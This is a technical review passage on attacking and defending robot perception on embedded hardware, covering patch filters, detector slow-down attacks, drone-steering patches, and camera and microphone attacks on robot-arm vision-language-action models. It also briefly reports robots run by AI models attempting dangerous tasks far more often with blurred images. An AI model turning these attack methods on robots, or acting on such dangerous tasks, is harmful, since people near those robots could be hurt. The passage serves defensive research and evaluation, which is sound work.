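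Fog and noise cause a particular problem for quantised networks, because calibration fixes each quantiser's range in advance. The corruption shifts activations to a different part of that range, and several distinct values may then round to the same level. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) measured the effect on a vision transformer in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 55.6 per cent at full precision but 28.4 per cent with 3-bit weights and activations, and corruption reduced accuracy 1.7 times as much in the 3-bit model.

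Their method, QuAR, shifts the activations back before the quantiser rounds them. If *μ*ₛ and *σ*ₛ are the mean and standard deviation of an activation on clean images, and *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are running estimates from the robot's recent images, it replaces activation *x* with

(1 − *λ*)*x* + *λ*[(*x* − *μ*ₜ)*σ*ₛ/*σ*ₜ + *μ*ₛ]

If clean images give a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and fog reduces these to 1 and 0.5, full correction changes an activation of 1.5 in fog to 3. Full correction can overshoot and erase differences that later layers need, so QuAR uses *λ* = 0.5 inside the network, which gives 2.25.

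The correction needs no backpropagation or second pass and uses only 0.17 MB of extra memory. It added more than 6 points of accuracy at every quantised precision, compared with 3.8 at full precision, and took 46 per cent less time than two other methods that avoid backpropagation. On an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano with batches of 64 images, methods that use backpropagation ran out of memory, and the correction was the most accurate of those that fitted. Collecting 64 frames from a 48-frame-per-second camera takes 1.3 seconds, so the memory result is more relevant to periodic adaptation than to steering. Even with the correction, the 3-bit network has less than two thirds of the full-precision network's accuracy on corrupted images.

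## Defences timed on embedded hardware

Filtering every camera frame before the network processes it delays a robot's reaction to everything, including obstacles that nobody has tampered with. Adversarial training adds no such delay, but the most accurate certified patch defences run the network many times per image. Most other defences are filters or detectors placed in front of the network, so their value to a robot depends on how long they take on its onboard computer.

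### What to measure

Throughput is the number of frames a system completes per second. Delay is the time between capturing a frame and getting its result. If a defence takes *t*₁ seconds and the network takes *t*₂, the delay is at least *t*₁ + *t*₂. Running the two in parallel on different processors can raise throughput to 1/max(*t*₁, *t*₂), but each frame still passes through both. A robot moving at speed *v* covers at least *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) before it can respond.

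A defence's mean latency can be low even when some frames are very slow. If a defence takes 20 milliseconds on 99 of every 100 frames and 300 milliseconds on the other, the mean is only 22.8 milliseconds, but at 30 frames per second a long pause occurs about every three seconds. Testers should therefore report the maximum latency and a high percentile, and time attacked frames as well as clean ones.

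The energy a defence adds per frame is the extra power it draws multiplied by the time it takes, measured on the robot's own board. Peak memory use matters more than the average. A timing run should take place inside the robot's casing, with its other programs running, and last until the temperature stops rising. A filter that does not use the graphics processor may still take CPU time from navigation.

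### How PatchBlock works

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage patch filter that runs on the CPU while the network runs on the GPU. The filter needs no retraining.

The first stage slides a square window across the image and copies out each piece. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose windows 50 pixels wide. Larger windows are faster to process but locate a patch less precisely.

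The second stage looks for windows that differ from the rest. It uses mutual information, which measures how much the pixel values *x* in one window reveal about the values *y* in its neighbours:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log[*p*(*x*, *y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

The mutual information between two parts of an image is zero if they are unrelated. It was unusually high for windows that overlapped a patch. Comparing each window only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the calculation time from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

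An isolation forest then picks out the unusual windows. It consists of many decision trees, each of which keeps splitting the data until every item is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual items end up alone after few splits. Among the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, for example, a cut at a random point between 2 and 40 isolates the 40 about 95 per cent of the time. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts with a high separation score,

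*S* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| × *V*/(*V*₁ + *V*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the means of the two groups, *V*₁ and *V*₂ their variances, and *V* the variance of all the values. In the example, a cut just below 40 scores about 16,000 and a cut between 3 and 4 about 13. PatchBlock treats the most unusual 1 per cent of windows as suspect.

The third stage flattens the suspect windows with singular value decomposition, which writes a window as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. PatchBlock keeps the patterns with the largest weights, stopping once they account for 85 to 90 per cent of the total. If the weights were 70, 18, 7 and 5, it would keep the first two. The flattened window replaces the original in the image, so a harmless window that the forest flags loses detail but does not disappear.

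### PatchBlock on two Jetson boards

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the filter on ImageNet photographs carrying the Google Adversarial Patch, an early and widely used design. The table gives accuracy and time per image.

| Board and network | No patch | Patch | Patch, with PatchBlock | PatchBlock time | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin, VGG-19 | 77.3% | 0.6% | 64.8% | 205 ms | 53 ms |
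| Orin, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 204 ms | 61 ms |
| Orin, ViT-16 | 84.4% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 198 ms | 95 ms |
| Orin Nano, VGG-19 | 78.2% | 0.7% | 65.5% | 317 ms | 113 ms |
| Orin Nano, ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 318 ms | 72 ms |
| Orin Nano, ViT-16 | 84.0% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 316 ms | 92 ms |

The filter restored most of the lost accuracy on every network, but it took two to four times as long to run as the network. Results with a second kind of patch, LAVAN, were similar. On the Orin Nano, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 3.3 to 70.7 per cent.

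Person detection uses larger images and takes longer. PatchBlock's filter took 0.78 seconds per image on the Orin and 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, a patch cut the YOLOv4 detector's score from 100 to 14.3 per cent, and PatchBlock raised it to 92.9 per cent. The two lower scores match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have involved very few people.

The "clean accuracy" in these results was measured on the undefended network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but none of their tables gives accuracy on clean images with the filter on. The omission matters because PatchBlock selects a fixed share of windows, so it alters clean images too.

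The PatchBlock paper also assumes an attacker who knows both the network and the defence, but reports no adaptive attack. Its test patches came from published methods that do not take PatchBlock into account. A patch with the same statistics as its surroundings would test the filter's central assumption.

### What the delay means at one metre per second

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest filtering two to four images at a time on the CPU so the GPU does not sit idle. The table shows the calculated effect for ResNet-50 on the Orin Nano. The last row assumes that the CPU can filter four images at once without slowing down and the GPU then processes them one by one.

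| Arrangement | Images per second | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 13.9 | 72 ms | 7 cm |
| Filter, then network | 2.6 | 390 ms | 39 cm |
| Filter and network working on successive images | 3.1 | 390 ms | 39 cm |
| Four images filtered at once | 12.6 | 610–630 ms | 61–63 cm |

Filtering images in batches of four nearly restores the original throughput but lengthens the delay. The first image waits for three more to arrive, and the last waits for the GPU to finish the other three. Assuming no slowdown is also optimistic, because PatchBlock already spreads the work on a single image across several processor cores.

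A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 1.38 metres before its person detector received the filtered image. Keeping that distance below 10 centimetres would limit the robot to 7 centimetres per second.

### ODDR and Jedi

PatchBlock is faster than *ODDR* (2023), a similar defence by several of the same researchers. Both cut the image into pieces, find outliers and reduce their detail. In ODDR's tests, reducing detail worked better than replacing suspect pixels with a single value, by up to 15 per cent on ImageNet, partly because it does less harm when pixels are wrongly suspected.

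Jedi looks for patches by measuring entropy, which is how varied the pixel values are. A plain grey window has an entropy of zero, while one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has the maximum, 8 bits. Printed patches tend to be crowded with detail and so have high entropy. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that detects attacks. It maps the entropy of the image, keeps the areas above a threshold, uses a small neural network to refine their shape, and fills them in from their surroundings. The main network then runs twice per frame, once on the original image and once on the repaired one, and a difference between its answers signals an attack.

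The threshold is a weak point. *PAD* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, argues that setting it requires prior knowledge of both clean images and patches. The normal level of entropy would change when a robot moved from a bare corridor into a cluttered workshop.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the three defences.

| Defence | Time per image | Energy per batch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | 0.317 s | 15.8 J |
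| ODDR | 0.431 s | 20.6 J |
| Jedi | 1.133 s | 48.9 J |

The time and energy columns appear to come from different computers. PatchBlock's time matches its result on the Orin Nano, but the energy estimates come from a laptop's power sensors. With two to four images in a batch, PatchBlock used roughly 4 to 8 joules per image on the laptop. An Orin Nano Super drawing its full 25 watts for 0.317 seconds would use about 8 joules, so its energy use could be similar, but confirming this would require a measurement on the board.

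PatchBlock may trade accuracy for speed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ODDR's accuracy under attack is only 1 to 3 per cent below the clean level, while PatchBlock left ResNet-50 about 12 percentage points below it. The tests may not be equivalent, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues leave ODDR and Jedi out of their accuracy comparison. In that comparison, reducing detail without first looking for outliers reached 66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.7 per cent for PatchBlock on the laptop.

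### Attacks that slow a detector down

Some attacks target the detector's running time. A detector such as YOLOv5 first proposes thousands of candidate boxes, many of them around the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, and compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. *C* candidates form *C*(*C* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 28 candidates give 378 pairs and 24,000 give about 288 million.

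In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) exploited this growth with a white-box digital attack that made the detector report objects in empty parts of the scene. The times in the table cover both the network and non-maximum suppression for 1,000 photographs on a Jetson NX.

| Detector | Clean, median | Clean, maximum | Attacked, median | Attacked, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 16.4 ms | 16.9 ms | 217.8 ms | 293.8 ms |
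| YOLOv5n | 11.5 ms | 12.0 ms | 128.9 ms | 258.7 ms |

Timings on clean images do not reveal this slowdown, since the slowest clean image took only half a millisecond longer than the median. In a full pipeline, YOLOv5s fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second when every image was attacked, and to 12.3 when a quarter were. On an A100 server processor, the same attack raised the time per image from 16 to 54 milliseconds, a much smaller factor than on the Jetson.

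PatchBlock adds about as much delay as this attack does at its worst, although the boards and networks differ. It takes 318 milliseconds per image on an Orin Nano, on every frame, whether or not there is an attack. For a moving robot, the delay from the defence is comparable to the harm from the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested only digital changes. They describe creating a printed patch that works without the attacker knowing the network as an open problem. An attacker would currently need access to the camera data, which would also allow simpler sabotage.

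### Keeping the detector on time

Chen and colleagues list three possible defences. A time limit stops non-maximum suppression early, but engineers must retune it for each board, and frames that follow a slow one may go unprocessed. A cap on the number of candidates bounds the work but may discard real objects in a crowded scene. The third defence is adversarial training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, developed the third option into a method called Underload. They start from the time each frame allows. If *T* is that time and *T*ₙ the network's share of it, then *C* candidates fit when

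*αC*²/*S* + *βC*/*B* < *T* − *T*ₙ

where *S* is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, *B* is the bandwidth between GPU and CPU, and *α* and *β* are constants measured on the board. At 30 frames per second, a network that takes 19 milliseconds leaves about 14 for the boxes. On Jetson boards the comparisons dominate, while on desktop cards data transfer does.

Underload then trains the detector on attacked images, concentrating the alterations on the background, where false objects appear most easily. Masks leave part of the image unprotected by this training. Larger masks preserve more accuracy on clean images but let through more false boxes, so the method shrinks them until the board can handle the number of boxes. The table gives times with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up networks.

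| Detector and board | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Underload, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 40.3 ms |

Underload removed almost all of the delay the attack added, and Wang and colleagues report that the frame rate on the Orin NX recovered from 13 to 43 frames per second. But switching detectors worked nearly as well. The attack slowed an undefended YOLOv8s by less than 4 milliseconds, probably because YOLOv8 proposes one box at each image location, while YOLOv5 proposes three.

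How much Underload reduces accuracy on clean images depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, it lowered YOLOv5s's clean score from 73.3 to 68.9 per cent and raised its score under the Overload attack from 4.5 to 53.3 per cent. On driving scenes, where vehicles and pedestrians are often small, the clean score fell from 50.7 to 34.6 per cent, and the score under attack reached only 26.5 per cent. A vehicle using Underload would lose almost a third of its clean detection score to guard against an attack that requires access to its camera data.

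Wang and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained detector, as an adaptive test requires. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the default attack was much stronger than the single-grey-level change used in training, altering each value in a 640 × 640 image by about 16 grey levels on average.

Detectors that do not use non-maximum suppression remove the weak point. DETR, which uses a transformer, outputs a fixed number of boxes, such as 100. Wang and colleagues ran DETR and its faster successor, RT-DETR, on an Orin NX with images containing up to 100 objects, and processing time barely changed with the number of objects. They did not attack either model. In 2024, they judged such detectors still too slow for real-time use on embedded boards.

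### What GuardAI has tested

GuardAI, a three-year EU project that began in October 2024, develops defences for AI on drones and road vehicles. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes the project's first results. Several of the methods are forms of purification, which tries to remove an attacker's changes from the input before the network processes it.

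VisionGuard purifies camera images with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into pictures in many small steps. It adds noise to the image to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. VisionGuard takes as few as 30 steps, compared with 1,000 for a typical standard model. A "distilled" version uses a smaller network trained to imitate the original. The table gives times per image on a Jetson Xavier NX.

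| Purifier | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | CelebA-HQ (larger photographs of faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 4.70 s | 214.4 s |
| VisionGuard | 0.22 s | 7.57 s |
| VisionGuard, distilled | 0.14 s | 3.15 s |

The distilled version is much faster, but it still needs over three seconds to process a face photograph before the classifier runs. Only the tiny CIFAR-10 images take a fraction of a second.

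Purification also lowers accuracy on clean images. On aerial photographs, which are closest to the intended use on drones, it fell from 87.1 to 70.9 per cent. Under a PGD attack, accuracy on these photographs was 63.0 per cent with purification and zero without it. The distilled version lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8 to 80.6 per cent.

Pikoulis and colleagues reported an adaptive attack on a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling. The attack approximates the purifier's gradient and averages it over repeated runs to cope with randomness. VisionGuard kept 78.4 per cent accuracy, the distilled version 74.3 per cent and standard diffusion 55.7 per cent. But Pikoulis and colleagues attribute VisionGuard's advantage to its fixed sequence of steps, which masks the gradient and makes the approximation ineffective. The 78.4 per cent may therefore greatly overstate the defence's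 robustness.

LightPure, a lighter purifier for road images, suppresses faint fine detail and then restores edges with a small network. It runs at 17 frames per second, or about 59 milliseconds per frame, but Pikoulis and colleagues do not name the device. A related method, DU-AP, cleans lidar data after software arranges the points as a flat image. The project ran it on a demonstration vehicle with a Jetson Orin and a 16-beam lidar. That test compared results with the network's own outputs on clean data, so it measured how well DU-AP restored those outputs, including any mistakes in them.

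Pikoulis and colleagues stress that both methods add less than 1 per cent to the main network's parameter count. Parameter count is a poor guide to delay, however. PatchBlock contains no neural network, yet it takes longer to run than the networks it protects.

SaliSAM removes adversarial patches from images. It finds the areas the detector responds to most strongly, outlines them with a general-purpose segmentation network, and fills them in. In one test on pedestrians, it recovered 85.8 per cent of successfully attacked images and spoiled 1.0 per cent of clean ones. In one on everyday objects, it recovered 56.3 per cent and spoiled 2.4 per cent. Pikoulis and colleagues give no timing, and SaliSAM currently processes every image, attacked or not.

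Filters that remove a patch cannot restore what it covered. In GuardAI's aerial tests, plain grey squares placed on objects reduced a detector's average precision from 0.99 to 0.17, about as much as squares of random pixels did. Much of that drop probably occurred because the squares hid small objects.

The project is also developing ways to detect attacks. One method reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and counts the bits that differ from a reference. The planned tests use the clean original of each degraded image as the reference, but a moving robot does not have that original. Such fingerprints are also designed to ignore small changes, so they are unlikely to reveal a faint attack. Another method, C-EDL, estimates when the network's answer is too uncertain to accept. GuardAI (2026) announced that C-EDL cut the share of attacked inputs the system accepts by 90 per cent in the best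 case. A robot that rejects a frame still needs something to act on, such as its last reliable estimate.

### Measured costs side by side

The table collects the defences with published times. The scores come from different tasks and attacks, so they do not rank the defences.

| Defence and task | Score under attack | Added delay per image | Energy | Device | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
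| PatchBlock, ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 204 ms | Not given | Jetson Orin | None reported |
| PatchBlock, ResNet-50 | 66.0% | 318 ms | 15.8 J per batch, on a laptop | Orin Nano | None reported |
| PatchBlock, person detection | 92.9% | 1,384 ms | Not given | Orin Nano | None reported |
| ODDR, classification | 1–3% below clean | 431 ms | 20.6 J per batch, on a laptop | Apparently Orin Nano | Discussed in *ODDR* |
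| Jedi | Not in the comparison | 1,133 ms | 48.9 J per batch, on a laptop | Apparently Orin Nano | Not in the comparison |
| Underload, YOLOv5s on everyday photographs | 53.3% | Under 1 ms | Not given | Orin NX | Unclear |
| VisionGuard distilled, faces | 74.3% | 3,146 ms | Not given | Xavier NX | Yes, with masked gradients |

Only Underload leaves the robot's reaction time unchanged. None of these tests reports energy use measured on the Jetson itself, results from a run long enough to heat the board, or timings taken while a robot's navigation software was also running.

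A slow filter might still be useful as an alarm. A printed patch usually stays in view for many frames, so a robot could run its network on every frame but check only a few each second for patches, slowing down when it finds one. PatchBlock could not act as an alarm in its present form, because it marks a fixed share of windows as suspect in every image. The detecting version of Jedi gives a yes-or-no answer, but each check takes 1.13 seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second would travel more than a metre.

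## Simulated and laboratory robots that act on what they see

When a robot acts on its network's output, feedback can shrink an error that looks serious in an open-loop test, or amplify a small error until the task fails.

### How feedback treats a perception error

Consider a drone that tries to stay level with a person standing in front of it. Let *e* be the person's true sideways distance from the centre of the drone's view, and *b* the network's error in the current frame, both in metres. A simple controller moves the drone sideways at a speed of *k*(*e* + *b*). If each frame lasts Δ*t* seconds, then

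*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*e*ₜ − *ab*ₜ, where *a* = *k*Δ*t*

With *k* = 1 per second and 48 frames per second, *a* is about 0.02. An error in one frame therefore moves the drone by about 2 per cent of that error, and each accurate frame afterwards removes about 2 per cent of the remaining offset. The table gives the result for four kinds of error.

| Error in the network's output | Effect on the drone's position |
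|---|---|
| 1 m in a single frame | 2 cm, falling to under 1 cm after a second |
| Random in every frame, typically 1 m | Typically 10 cm |
| 1 m to the same side in every frame | 64 cm after one second, 95 cm after three, never more than 1 m |
| Output stuck at "1 m to the right", wherever the person is | 1 m further every second, without limit |

Feedback averages out random errors, but a steady error moves the drone off position. A constant bias moves it only a limited distance, because the drone's movement changes the camera image until the estimate reaches zero. If the output no longer depends on the person's position, moving doesn't correct the estimate, so the drone keeps going.

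Per-frame accuracy does not distinguish scattered errors from consecutive ones. Suppose two networks are each wrong by a metre in 10 per cent of frames over one minute. If the errors are scattered and fall to the left as often as to the right, the drone typically strays by about 3 centimetres. If they all fall to the same side in one six-second run, it ends up a metre away. At a following distance of 1.5 metres and with a 60-degree field of view, the person would then be outside the picture, and the drone could not recover even if its perception were accurate from then on.

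With a larger *k*, the drone follows a moving person more closely but also reacts more to errors. At *k* = 4, the single bad frame moves it 8 centimetres.

Robot arms have fewer chances to recover, because they cannot undo some mistakes, such as dropping a cup. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, note that even one wrong action can change what the robot faces next and make recovery progressively harder. Small risks also add up over long tasks. An arm that completes each stage of a task 95 per cent of the time will complete ten stages in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

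### Luring a nano-drone with another drone

PULP-Frontnet is a public network for the Crazyflie nano-drone that estimates a person's position from a greyscale image of 160 × 96 pixels. An attacker who controls its output can steer the drone, and two studies from 2023 tried this.

In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) designed a patch for a second drone to carry. In this white-box attack, the attacker could choose the printed pattern and, by flying, change its size and position in the victim's camera image, but had no access to the victim's data. The researchers optimised the pattern and its position together, then refined the position from many random starting points. They tested the attack on recorded images, without flying a drone.

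*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) followed with flight tests. The attacking drone carried two patches, one on each side of a board, and turned to switch between them. The team also tested patches on the quantised network, using a loss that measured how far its output was from the position the attacker wanted. A patch computed on the full-precision network gave a mean loss of 0.052, nearly as good as the 0.046 for one computed on the quantised network. When the patch's placement was random and fixed in advance, the losses were 0.401 and 0.162. A well-optimised patch therefore lost little effectiveness when the precision changed, in line with the software experiments on small images. However, the team ran this test by loading the rounded weights into a floating-point model, which may not reproduce the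 drone chip's integer arithmetic.

In the flights, the attacker wanted the victim to follow a smooth curve that ranged half a metre to either side.

| Present in the flight space | Victim's mean distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only, no attack | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The attack brought the victim closer to the chosen path, but the effect was modest. The lowest figure also overstates the attack's effect, because Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person distracted the victim during the second half of that flight and happened to lead it nearer the path. If the curve resembled a sine wave, a drone hovering at its centre would have been about 0.32 metres from the curve on average. Drag on the patch also kept the attacking drone slow. The flights are good evidence that a patch can draw a drone away from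 the person it should follow, but weak evidence for the "full control" that the studies describe as the goal.

The team computed the patches beforehand on a server graphics processor. They describe the quantised network as the version for the drone's hardware and wrote their own implementation of it. This implies that the victim's perception ran on board, although they never say so explicitly. The attacking drone steered using the positions of both drones in room coordinates. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would need another way to measure these positions.

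A filter like the one on Cereda and colleagues' person-following drone would probably suppress the effect of a patch seen only briefly, but it would help much less against a patch that another drone keeps in view.

### Moving to get a better view

Movement can also be a defence, because a pattern that fools a network from one angle may fail from another. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes REIN-EAD, a system that chooses its own viewpoints. At each step, a network extracts features from the camera image, and a transformer combines them with features from earlier views to update the answer. A small policy network then sets how far to turn the viewpoint horizontally and vertically. The full system takes up to 16 steps.

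Training has two phases. The perception part first learns from views that random camera movements produce. Perception and policy then train together by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries movements and receives a reward for each:

*r*ₜ = *L*(*ŷ*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − *γL*(*ŷ*ₜ, *y*)

Here *L* is the size of the error, *ŷ*ₜ the answer after step *t*, *y* the correct answer and *γ* a discount of 0.95. A view that cuts the error from 1.2 to 0.5 earns 1.2 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725. Adding up the discounted rewards for a sequence cancels the intermediate errors and leaves the initial error minus the discounted final one. The policy therefore earns no extra reward for a view that reduces the error briefly but leads to a wrong answer. An earlier version, EAD, looked only one step ahead and often returned to views it had already tried.

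The training images include patches that Yang and colleagues computed against the feature network once, before training, so they did not have to keep computing new attacks.

The main test was face recognition on three-dimensional models of faces. The attacker wore patterned glasses meant to make the system accept the attacker as someone else. The camera could move about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down, which kept the policy from finding an angle that hid the pattern. The table gives results for 3DAdv, an attack designed to work from many angles, and for an adaptive attack on each version.

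| Version | Clean accuracy | Success of 3DAdv | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Random movement, averaging the views | 90.4% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Recurrent perception, no learned policy | 90.2% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| EAD, with a learned policy | 89.9% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Full REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

Another table in the same paper gives the undefended figure for 3DAdv as 89 per cent, which does not affect the comparison. Extra views alone helped little against a pattern made to work from many angles. Learning to combine the views gave the largest gain, and choosing them well stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded.

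The adaptive attack, which optimised the glasses for random viewpoints within the permitted range, succeeded against the full system 4.2 per cent of the time. That looks too low. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary 3DAdv pattern, which succeeded 7.4 per cent of the time, so a properly optimised adaptive attack should do at least as well. The lower score suggests that the search had trouble finding a good pattern. Yang and colleagues also attacked the perception and policy parts separately, with success rates of about 2 per cent. The most direct method, following the gradient through the entire sequence of views, succeeded 7.3 per cent of the time against the four-step EAD but needed too much memory for the 16-step REIN-EAD.

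On scanned everyday objects, patterns made without regard to the defence fooled REIN-EAD at most 4.3 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 29.0 per cent of the time. The best competing defence failed against 45.1 per cent of adaptive attacks. In the driving simulator CARLA, four kinds of patch reduced an undefended vehicle detector's average precision from 81 per cent to between 28 and 39 per cent, and REIN-EAD kept it at 82 per cent or above. Those patches targeted only the detector, so the result does not show how well REIN-EAD would work in traffic against an attacker who knows about the defence.

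The computation took 11.5 milliseconds on a desktop RTX 3090 Ti, including 8.1 milliseconds for the feature network that an undefended system also needs. This appears to be the time for one view, in which case 16 views would take 0.18 seconds on that card. Even at 8 bits each, the system's 57.5 million parameters would need about seven times the 8 MB of memory beside a nano-drone's GAP8 chip, but they would fit easily on a Jetson.

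Moving is probably a greater burden, but these tests did not measure it because the simulated camera jumps instantly to each new angle. A robot 1.5 metres from an object must travel about half a metre to see it from 20 degrees to the side, which takes half a second at one metre per second. The object tests allowed 90 degrees to either side, or up to 2.4 metres of travel each way. This extra travel would also use up some of a drone's flight time. The method would be better suited to a robot that can stop to inspect a doubtful sign than to one that must avoid an obstacle immediately.

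### Disturbed cameras and microphones on robot arms

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that disturb a robot's sensors without placing a patch in the scene. The attacks targeted four vision-language-action models for robot arms: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. The attacker knew nothing about the models and could affect only the light, sound or electromagnetic signals that reached the sensors.

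The six camera attacks blind the sensor with a laser, project false images, add coloured stripes (with laser light or electromagnetic interference), splice parts of the picture together, or use ultrasound to make an image stabiliser blur the picture. The two microphone attacks drown out the spoken instruction or add a false one telling the robot not to move. Lu and colleagues recorded the effects of some attacks on real sensors, took others from published descriptions, and reproduced them all in software at several strengths. They ran the models in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks.

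The real tests used a Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone, and each model trained on one hour of recordings of the arm moving blocks. Each cell in the table gives the simulated success rate, followed by the number of successes in ten real trials. The simulated rates are averages over LIBERO's four task groups, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
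|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% / 5 | 97% / 8 | 94% / 10 | 86% / 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0% / 0 | 48% / 0 | 53% / 0 | 61% / 0 |
| Projected image | 39% / 0 | 93% / 1 | 91% / 1 | 84% / 0 |
| Stripes, electromagnetic | 46% / 0 | 96% / 0 | 93% / 6 | 84% / 0 |
| Spliced picture | 2% / 0 | 66% / 0 | 76% / 0 | 76% / 0 |
| Stripes, laser | 6% / 0 | 83% / 0 | 76% / 3 | 78% / 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% / 0 | 45% / 0 | 61% / 1 | 68% / 0 |
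| Instruction drowned out | 0% / 0 | 62% / 7 | 18% / 0 | 38% / 3 |
| False instruction added | 47% / 3 | 2% / 0 | 78% / 9 | 86% / 9 |

The simulator and the real arm gave similar results in the microphone tests but not in most of the camera tests, although Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the two. With a projected image, π0-fast succeeded 84 per cent of the time in simulation but in none of ten trials on the arm. Ten trials is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 84 per cent would fail all ten only about once in 90 million sets of ten. The simulator greatly underestimated the danger for three of the four models.

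Memorised scenes may explain part of the gap. When Lu and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98 per cent of tasks in the group where the objects reveal what to do, but only 10 per cent in the group where the same scene can have several goals. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may similarly have memorised how scenes, instructions and actions go together. A model that has memorised a simulated kitchen can finish a task there with a damaged picture, but this would not help in an unfamiliar kitchen. Real interference may also have affected more of the image than the software versions did.

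The arm's failures included collisions, dropped objects and attempts to grasp the wrong thing, all of which could do more harm than simply stopping.

As a defence, Lu and colleagues trained the models further on data in which 30 per cent of the images were disturbed. Against medium-strength ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from almost zero to 44 per cent, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68 to 97 per cent. Against spliced pictures, OpenVLA's rose only from 4 to 16 per cent. Success on clean images usually fell only slightly, though π0's success rate on long tasks fell from 85 to 77 per cent.

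These gains apply to familiar disturbances, because training and testing used the same six camera attacks. Lu and colleagues measured the gains only in simulation, where the undefended models had looked much more robust than they did on the arm. All the models ran on a desktop RTX 4090, so the tests do not show whether a compressed version on an embedded computer would keep the gains.

Ordinary blur can also affect whether a model recognises danger. In the news report *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, Antipov (2026) describes tests by the company Robocurve in which five general-purpose AI models controlled a two-armed robot. The models attempted dangerous tasks in 81 of 300 trials with clear images and 263 of 300 with blurred ones. These figures count attempts with harmless props, not injuries, and Antipov does not say where the models ran.

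### Fine-tuning a robot arm to resist a patch

Yin and Zhang's VLAGuard framework addresses printed patches in the workspace. Many vision-language-action models assign a weight to every part of the image when they choose an action, and the weights add up to 1. If a patch receives a weight of 0.7, only 0.3 remains for the gripper, the target object and everything else. Yin and Zhang designed a white-box patch attack that increases the weight on the patch and keeps it there from frame to frame.

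Their defence fine-tunes the model with two copies of it. A fixed "teacher" sees clean images, while a "student" sees the same images with a patch added. Training adjusts only the student's visual encoder, the part that turns an image into features, to minimise

*L* = 1.0*L*(attention) + 0.5*L*(features) + 0.3*L*(geometry) + 0.3*L*(time)

The attention term makes the student attend to the same places as the teacher. The other terms keep its image features close to the teacher's, preserve the spatial structure of the parts relevant to the instruction, and match how attention shifts between frames. The finished model has the same size and structure as the original, so the defence adds no computation at run time.

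The table gives OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO. EDPA-AF is an earlier fine-tuning defence meant to keep the features of the whole image stable.

| Version | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100.0% |
| EDPA-AF | 26.5% | 27.2% | 96.6% |
| VLAGuard's fine-tuning | 23.3% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

Without the attention term, the failure rate under attack rose to 87.5 per cent, so that term provides most of the protection. Even a random pattern doubled the original model's failure rate. The fine-tuning nearly eliminated that increase too, which would be useful on a robot that is never attacked.

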